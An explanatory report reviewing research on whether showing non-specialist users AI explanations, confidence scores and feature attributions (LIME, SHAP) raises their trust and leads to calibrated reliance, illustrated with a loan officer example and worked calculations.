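# Does Showing People How an AI Model Works Improve Their Trust in It?

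## What does it mean to show a model's internals, and how is trust measured?

Many AI tools show users both an answer and something about how the tool reached it. For instance, a loan officer opens an application and sees a recommendation to decline it, the figure 87%, and a short list of reasons: high existing debt, two late payments, and eight months in the current job. The officer knows lending well but has no training in machine learning, and so is a non-specialist user, as are most of the nurses, doctors and software engineers who work with AI tools.

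Designers add the percentage and the reasons hoping that the officer will trust the tool, and will trust it in the right cases. They can achieve the first without the second. An officer who follows every recommendation trusts the tool a great deal, but turns away every good applicant it misjudges.

### Four kinds of display

In this report, "model internals" means information about how a model reached its output. An explanation is any display meant to show why a model gave its output, whether or not the display is accurate. Four kinds of explanation matter most for non-specialist users, and they differ in how closely they reflect what happened inside the model.

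A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Many models that sort cases into categories compute this number while producing the answer, so the officer's 87% may come directly from that calculation. The score can still be inaccurate, because the calculation doesn't guarantee that 87 out of 100 applications with that score will turn out as predicted. A language model can also write a percentage as ordinary text, generating it word by word like the rest of its prose.

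Feature attributions are numbers or highlights that indicate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Usually a separate procedure estimates them after the model has answered, for example by covering parts of an image and recording how the output changes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people attribution heatmaps alongside an AI's answers to visual puzzles. Attributions depend on the model's behaviour, but they are approximations. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, point out that different methods often give conflicting attributions for the same model and case.

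Reasoning text comes in two forms that look alike on a screen. A reasoning trace is the text a language model generates before its answer, which the user sees in full or as a summary. A rationale is text the model generates after its answer. The trace at least feeds into the answer, because the model takes it as input. A rationale plays no part in producing the answer and may only justify it. A trace can still mislead, and *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites Turpin's finding that step-by-step explanations from language models may not represent the actual reasons for their predictions.

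Activation readings use the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A further procedure translates some of these numbers into labels people can understand, such as a topic or a sign of uncertainty. These labels are someone's interpretation of the numbers and can be wrong.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports what actually produced the output. If the bank's tool got its list of reasons from a careful attribution method, the two late payments probably did lower the score. If the bank instead gave the decision to a language model and asked it to write suitable reasons, the same list could appear even though the late payments had no influence. The officer couldn't tell these cases apart by looking at the list. A faithful explanation doesn't make a decision correct, but it is most useful when the decision is bad, because it shows the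 officer the bad reason behind it.

### Where the expectation came from

The idea that people will trust a machine once they understand it is older than current AI. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, starts with accidents. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Following earlier work, Lee and See called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

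Lee and See defined trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that another person or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. People base this attitude on three sorts of information about automation: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations give people information about process. Lee and See wrote that operators will tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and these seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. Their first piece of advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also advised designers to show the automation's past performance and to reveal its intermediate results in a form that operators could follow. They thought simpler, less capable automation might sometimes be the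 better choice if people could judge it better.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Its official page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" a new generation of AI systems. Slides by the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions a user might ask, including "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" An explanation might well help with the first two, but correcting an error also requires a known way to report, fix or undo it.

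Lee and See and DARPA both qualified "trust" with "appropriate" or "appropriately", but much of the research that followed dropped the qualifier. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), many studies assume, openly or tacitly, that explainability increases trust. Earlier reviewers had named this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis. One of the paper's examples is the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, an early and popular attribution method. The LIME paper showed that an explanation can expose a prediction that nobody should trust, but its argument for explanations in general referred to "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively". Visser and colleagues write that the field has worried about disuse and neglected the danger of trusting too much.

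Ashley Suh, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, has raised concerns that developers present AI systems as explainable without checking this with the people who are supposed to understand them.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behavior, whether a user follows the tool's recommendation, and researchers can count it directly. Many experiments have reported one as the other. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments from 2019. In Lai and Tan's, people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, and heatmaps increased their "trust", which Lai and Tan defined as the share of cases in which people followed the machine. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of an algorithm for university admissions. People understood the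 algorithm better, but their trust, measured on a survey scale, did not change. The experiments measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, even though both were presented as findings about trust.

Questionnaires and behaviour can disagree even within one experiment. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that is shaped by beliefs and leads to an intention, then an action. Time pressure and the effort of engaging the automation also affect whether people use it. Self-confidence matters a good deal, since people who rate their own skill highly are more inclined to do the job by hand. A loan officer who distrusts a tool may still follow it if every override requires a memo, while another may praise the tool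 and seldom open it.

Neither measure shows whether the user was right to rely on the tool. To assess that, researchers look for calibrated reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. In the most common test, the officer decides alone, then sees the AI's recommendation and may change the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes when the two disagree. An officer who was right can keep the correct decision or switch to the AI's wrong one, and an officer who was wrong can switch to the AI's correct recommendation or keep the wrong decision. When the officer and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't infer reliance from the final decision, because the officer might have ignored the recommendation.

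Researchers have not settled how to treat those cases of agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found three ways of scoring them. For example, an officer might already plan to decline a sound application, see a mistaken AI recommendation to decline, and then decline it. The traditional view, used in ten of the experiments, counts this as over-reliance. The appropriateness view, used in another ten, excludes the case because the AI did not change the decision. The dominance view, used in two, classifies reliance by whether the AI's influence did good or harm, and counts this case as detrimental reliance.

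The metrics vary just as much. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance, the failure to follow correct advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since a user can report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. Their review also gives reason for caution about the behavioural results, because the participants in 20 of the experiments were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Nearly all the metrics require a fixed right answer, which much of generative AI's output does not have.

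### What accuracy can and cannot show

Counting how often people follow the AI is not enough, as an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows. In a version adapted to loans, the AI is right about six applications out of nine, and the officer follows it on six, a reliance rate of two-thirds. If the officer follows the six correct recommendations and overrules the three wrong ones, all nine decisions are correct. If the officer instead follows three correct recommendations and all three wrong ones, at the same reliance rate, only three decisions are correct.

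*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It compares participants' actual score, B, with two benchmarks. The first, R, is the best expected score anyone could reach by choosing between the person's judgement and the AI's on each case. The second, Rm, is the best score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap R − Rm is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the gap Rm − B is the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. An explanation that only makes people more compliant can narrow the first gap if they were too sceptical before, but it doesn't help them identify the AI's mistakes.

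A simpler calculation needs just two rates, which Cohen and colleagues report for each of their conditions. The agreement rate is the share of the AI's correct answers that users accept. The error recovery rate is the share of its wrong answers for which users reach the correct answer instead, so rejecting one wrong answer in favour of another does not count. Every case is one where the AI is either right or wrong, and therefore:

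team accuracy = (AI accuracy × agreement rate) + (AI error rate × error recovery rate)

Suppose the loan tool is right 60% of the time, and officers accept 80% of its correct recommendations and fix 25% of its wrong ones. Team accuracy is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 58%. The bank then adds an explanation to the screen, and officers accept 90% of the correct recommendations but fix only 10% of the wrong ones. Team accuracy is still 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 58%. In a yes-or-no decision like this one, the officers now follow the tool in 90% of all cases instead of 78%, with no gain in accuracy.

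The numbers above are invented, but real results follow the same pattern. In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw only the AI's answer accepted it on 62.5% of the questions it got right, and answered correctly on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. The formula gives an accuracy of 48.5%, which matches the recorded result and is lower than the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

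Mishra and colleagues found a shift similar to the loan officers' in an experiment with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI combined two assessments, one from photographs and one from technical specifications. When the screen showed that the two agreed, people followed the AI's advice more. The experimenters had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so knowing that they agreed could not help people decide which advice to follow.

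A more accurate tool makes this kind of shift harder to notice. Suppose the loan tool is right 90% of the time and the officers change as before, with agreement rising from 80% to 90% and recovery falling from 25% to 10%. Team accuracy rises from 74.5% to 82%, even though the officers now catch fewer of the tool's mistakes. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that the explanation had improved the officers' judgement.

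## Do people say they trust a tool more when it explains itself?

Usually they do, but not by much. Atf and Lewis searched for research on explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024, which returned 1,305 results, and combined the findings of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring that correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with differences in explainability.

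The narrow interval describes only the average, and results vary considerably between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, so more than three-quarters of the spread in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of roughly 0.095, which implies that about 95% of comparable studies would have a true correlation between 0.01 and 0.37. A designer who adds an explanation to a new tool might find anything from almost no link with trust to a moderate one.

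The average is also doubtful because it pools very different studies. Some of the 90 studies used interactive dashboards, others used written narratives or charts, and 17 focused on data governance and ethics. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They don't explain how they converted interviews into correlation coefficients. They also give a second version of the main result (0.194, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210) and call the link "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. A small positive link is still plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

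### From correlation to effect

Even a solid correlation would not show that explanations cause trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 286 people to answer multiple-choice questions with help from a virtual agent that was right about 70% of the time. They randomly assigned each person one of seven types of explanation, or none. Afterwards, everyone rated how explainable the agent was and how much they trusted it.

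The two ratings correlated at 0.56, far above the average in the meta-analysis. Yet no group trusted the agent significantly more than any other, including the group that received no explanations. That group's average trust score was 63.1. The averages for the seven explanation types ranged from 60.5 to 66.2, and four were below 63.1. The type of explanation also made no difference to how often people followed the agent's advice.

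Both results can be true because someone who likes a tool will probably rate it well on every questionnaire, so the ratings can rise and fall together even if the explanation did nothing. People who saw no explanations rated the agent's explainability 158 on average, while those who saw probability scores rated it 145. With about 36 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on trust.

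Newer experiments have found a small effect. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain models, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Participants rated each chart once on its own and once beside an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, trust in the charted model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, and people's sense that they understood that model rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Statistically, the gain in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust, but the study did not test what participants actually understood.

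The texts were also partly promotional. GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies, and the circuit-board text ended with a statement that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That scenario produced one of the two largest gains in trust. People may not have read much of the added text, though. It had six headed sections, but they spent only about 5% longer on the pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance.

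The form of the explanation may matter little. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, visual displays and plain language in a tool for Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. Total trust scores rose significantly with all three, from 56.4 to 59.9 in the case of rules. The total includes questions about how familiar the system seems, and an explanation can raise those scores without making the tool seem more reliable. However, ratings of reliability and competence also rose.

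### Explanations with nothing in them

If the form matters little and people may not read the text closely, an explanation with no content might work almost as well as an informative one. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing.

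In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

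| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Groups of ten are too small for a firm conclusion, and all the participants had a background in IT. The supposedly empty text also promised the best result to anyone who took the recommended meal. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

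Later and larger experiments support part of this finding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, and then tested them without help. During practice, a third received useful explanations, a third empty ones and a third none. The people given useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than those given empty ones, and earned larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. However, they were no more satisfied with their explanations than the group given empty ones. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had the same outcome with chess puzzles, except that empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none. Both experiments measured satisfaction, not trust, so they are only loose replications of the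 diet-app result.

The content of an explanation does matter in some settings. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human, not a machine. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, gave people an image-recognition system with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. When the explanations made little sense, people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. One plausible reason is that people can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture, but they have nothing to dispute in an explanation like "necessary for the algorithm".

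More detail doesn't reliably raise trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students in an online course whose essays were graded by other students. An algorithm then adjusted each grade for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only the final grade, a second also read a paragraph about the adjustment, and a third saw all of this plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

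Across all the students, the amount of detail had no significant effect on trust, but it did affect trust among those whose grade was lower than they had expected. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average trust was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the paragraph and 2.77 with the full figures. Kizilcec suggests that the figures either confused these students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The groups were small, however. One of the four questions in the trust score also asked how well students understood the grading, so a clear paragraph could raise the score without changing anyone's trust.

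### Who responds most

People with little technical knowledge may gain the most reassurance from an explanation, but the evidence is weak. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in DashAI, a program for building machine-learning models without programming, on ten novices and ten machine-learning experts. The novices reported more trust and rated the explanations more favourably than the experts, who more often found them incomplete.

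The experiment had only 20 people, and the difference in how the two groups rated the explanations was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.082). The answers to the trust questionnaire were also not very consistent with each other. More importantly, everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so the novices may have been more trusting from the start.

Truss and colleagues measured how each person's trust changed, and found larger increases among different kinds of people. Trust rose more among those who seldom used explanation tools, which fits the DashAI pattern, but also among those who often used AI in everyday life and those with higher degrees. The measure of experience with explanation tools seems unreliable. In this general online sample, 59% said they used such tools at least weekly, so many of them may have understood the question more broadly than the researchers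 intended.

### When a display lowers trust

A display can also give people reasons for doubt. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in a set of scientific papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and points out relevant claims that the answer omits. The interface checks the output more than it shows how the model works, but it is also meant to help users judge an answer.

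Twenty-six researchers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface with links to sources for another. In both tasks, they used four papers about Mars exploration to improve a draft written by a language model. Their trust in the language model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a small-to-medium difference (d = 0.44, p = 0.015).

Participants edited the model's draft about as much with PaperTrail as with the ordinary interface. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft participants kept, where 1 means they changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is not a significant difference. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was close to zero (0.06).

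Time pressure probably explains some of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of them mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they had depended on the AI more because of it. The fall in trust may also have occurred partly because PaperTrail's interface annoyed some participants. They found it harder to use, and ratings of trust and usability correlated at more than 0.7 for both interfaces. The researchers also discarded the data of 12 people who had finished the study, for reasons such as rushing or typing gibberish.

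The edited drafts give no sign that PaperTrail made these researchers more careful, although the questionnaires alone would suggest it had. A rise in reported trust may not reflect a change in behaviour either. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of how an input would have to change to alter the output, and measured trust by whether people relied on the AI. Reliance rose significantly only when the explanation gave a range of values instead of a single one and people could see all the information about the case.

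People who report more trust in a tool feel better about it, which may decide whether they use it at all, but the tool may not deserve the extra trust. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the predictions were identical with and without the text, so the quarter-point rise in trust can't reflect better predictions. The participants might have trusted the models too little before or too much afterwards, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

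To test whether explanations move people's trust towards better answers, researchers have to vary the quality of the answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of AI answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. They then saw the same pairs with truthful explanations, which stated, for example, that an answer had no traceable source or might miss important points, and chose the better answer in 165. Reported trust moved towards the better answers because the explanations contained information about quality. However, six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the sample was narrower than it looks. In the other 135 comparisons, the explanations described the weaker answer's faults, but the workers still preferred it or had no preference.

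## Do confidence scores help people know when to rely on a tool?

A confidence score is a single number that gives information about the quality of an answer, and it can vary from one answer to the next.

A confidence score can help only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 answers marked 80% are right. A loan officer can't check this from one application, because even with a well-calibrated score, about 20 of every 100 answers marked 80% will be wrong.

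### How accurate are the scores?

A model's raw probabilities are often too high. Training raises the probability the model gives to the right category for each training example, and this can continue after it classifies all of them correctly. The probabilities move towards 100%, but the model still makes mistakes on new cases. Developers can rescale the scores to match the model's accuracy on cases they held back from training. The rescaled scores may be wrong again if the tool is used on a different kind of case.

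The percentages that language models write as text have similar faults. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models state how likely their answers were to be right. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. The error varied by task, so a user can't correct for it by subtracting nine points. Confidence was too high on hard logic questions and too low on an easier science quiz. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%.

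Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. People therefore need to know which model produced a confidence score to judge how far to rely on it.

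A model's internal estimate of its accuracy may also be better than the confidence score it gives. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this estimate and steers the stated percentage to match. The method improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

### What an accurate score can add

Suppose a loan officer who is right 70% of the time without help receives 100 recommendations from a tool whose confidence scores are perfectly accurate. The tool gives 50 of them a score of 90% and the other 50 a score of 60%.

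| Right decisions | 50 cases marked 90% | 50 cases marked 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides every case alone | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Officer follows every recommendation | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Officer follows only those marked 90% | 45 | 35 | 80 |

The officer does best by following the tool whenever its score is higher than the officer's own chance of being right. The officer doesn't need to know how the tool works to do this.

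However, the total of 80 assumes that the officer does equally well on both groups of cases. Applications that are hard for the tool may well be hard for people too. If the officer is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, the overall rate is still 70%. But the officer now gets 30 decisions right in the second group without the tool, the same number as by following it. The total falls back to 75, so the score has not helped the officer.

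Even in the good case, 20 of the 50 answers marked 60% are wrong, and the score can't show which ones because it is the same for all of them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that is right 60% of the time and marks every answer 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

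One way to measure that second ability is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher score, which would be 50% of the time by chance. Yona and colleagues report that language models usually reach 70% to 85% on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that reached 71% on this measure and gave wrong answers 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding answers with low scores, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

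### What people do with the scores

Mistakes shared by people and the model were a problem in an early experiment. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each made 40 predictions and could replace any with the model's. Some saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The model was right in 75% of cases, and people working alone were right in 65%.

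Participants who saw the scores chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the final decisions of those who saw scores were no more accurate. People were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low, so deciding those cases themselves didn't help, and when its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already. Each of the eight groups had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other people a chart of feature attributions instead of a score, and these people did not rely on the model more when its confidence was higher.

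Researchers at the University of Edinburgh updated this task in *Why not both?* (2025), with a threshold of $100,000. The paper reports 120 participants in its abstract but 112 in its methods section. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw the prediction's probability, a third also saw how often the model correctly classified people in each salary band, and a fourth saw all of this plus feature attributions. The model was again right 75% of the time.

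The three groups shown scores were significantly more accurate than the model, but the group shown only predictions was not. The study concludes that scores were enough to improve accuracy, but its other results make this less certain. The groups with the most information had started out more accurate, and the model's help did not significantly improve their decisions. Only the group shown the probability and the group shown no score improved significantly. Most of the benefit came in cases where the person was unsure and the model was confident. People who saw only the prediction also benefited in those cases, even though they didn't know the model was confident.

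Scores affected how much people said they relied on the model. In the group that saw only the prediction and its probability, self-rated reliance was 19% higher when the model was confident. Knowing the model's record in each salary band also seemed to affect reliance. The model was usually right when it confidently predicted a lower salary. When unsure participants saw such a prediction, those who knew the model's record switched to it in 89% of cases, compared with 60% for those who saw only the probability. For predictions of a higher salary, where the record was poor, the figures were 41% and 57%. The study did not test these differences for statistical significance.

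People who saw attributions learned more about the model. When asked which feature had mattered most in the model's prediction for a particular person, 64.3% of them answered correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. But people who saw attributions were no better at spotting wrong predictions.

People also weigh a score against their own confidence. The Edinburgh participants reported relying on the model 13% less when they felt sure of their own answer. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of a person's own confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. This is sensible if people know when they are right, but a confident person who is wrong may ignore a score that could have helped.

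### How people read a percentage

Unlike the loan officer in the example, real users often don't know what 90% confidence means. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between these interpretations during the interview.

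*Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025) reports similar doubts from seven people who tried out a mock loan system. One asked, "Is an accuracy score of 85% even good?" This question was about the system's overall accuracy, but the same person also wondered whether the confidence level applied to the decision or to its explanation. Two others thought 85% was too low. All seven came from Sunny's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends, so their answers show what confusions are possible but not how common they are. Whether 85% is good depends on how often the loan officer using the tool is right, which the screen doesn't show. It is good compared with an officer who is right 70% of the time, but not compared with one who is right 95% of the time.

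Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 adults in the United States. Each person saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a drug. Many answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a percentage (such as 85% or 30%), a label or a cautious sentence. The researchers varied this sign independently of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers only slightly higher than that of low-confidence answers, at 3.77 versus 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages received the lowest trust ratings of all the displays.

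Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer affected trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, so a tool that overstates its confidence may lose more trust later. Since each person saw only one answer, the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use an accurate score over time.

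### Confidence in words

In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. Users who don't ask have to judge from the text. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments which found that a model's apparent confidence affected how much people relied on it.

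A language model's explanation can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw. People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, while people's estimates were higher for it in only 59% to 60%, not far above chance. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are now old, so the size of this gap may have changed.

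Steyvers and colleagues produced long and short versions of the explanations, with median lengths of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5. People trusted answers with long explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they read only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

Wording that matched the model's internal probability did help people judge its answers. The researchers simulated a chatbot that hedges only when it should by keeping only the judgements where "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" happened to match the probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments,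 when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Small differences in phrasing matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". The paper's own experiment tested whether it helps to show where in an answer the uncertainty lies. Its 192 participants saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

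None of these displays made people more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% with no uncertainty shown and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% of cases. People who saw scores for each step opened fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. The quality of the scores may partly explain these results, since language models often report high confidence in wrong answers and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good scores.

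Yona and colleagues argue that models should hedge an answer only when they would be likely to give a conflicting one if asked again. If a model hedges everything, readers can't tell which answers it is less sure of. Hedging only inconsistent answers is easier than flagging every mistake, because it depends on how consistent the model is, not on whether it is right. But it would not warn readers when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

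## Do feature attributions and heatmaps help people spot a wrong answer?

Feature attributions can differ between two loan applications that have the same confidence score. If one decision depended on the applicant's debts and the other on the applicant's postcode, a loan officer has a reason to recheck the second. This works only if the attributions show the fault and the officer reads them correctly.

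### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known attribution methods, and both can work without access to the inside of a model.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a single decision by building a simple model that imitates the complicated one. For a loan application, it creates many altered copies, such as one with a different income and another with fewer late payments, and runs each through the bank's model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, such as a × income + b × debt, counting copies that closely resemble the original more heavily. The weights a and b are the attributions. For a photograph, LIME greys out different patches instead. The sum describes the model's behaviour only for cases close to the original. Because LIME generates the copies at random, a second run can give somewhat different attributions.

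SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

For example, a loan model might use only income and debt:

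| What the model knows about the applicant | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Income only | 60% |
| Debt only | 30% |
| Income and debt | 70% |

If income comes first, it adds 20 points (from 40% to 60%), and debt then adds 10 (from 60% to 70%). If debt comes first, it takes away 10 points (from 40% to 30%), and income then adds 40 (from 30% to 70%). The Shapley values are the averages:

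income = (20 + 40) / 2 = +30 points

debt = (10 − 10) / 2 = 0 points

The values add up to 30, the gap between the 40% the model starts from and the 70% it ends with. Shapley values always add up like this, which is part of their appeal. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Eleven features have almost 40 million possible orders, so SHAP software relies on sampling or mathematical shortcuts.

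The calculation is correct, but an officer who sees "income +30, debt 0" could easily conclude that the model didn't use the debt. In fact, debt moved the prediction 10 points against the applicant when considered on its own, and 10 points in the applicant's favour once income was included. An officer might want to question that, since it could be an accident of the bank's old records, but a bar of length zero doesn't show it.

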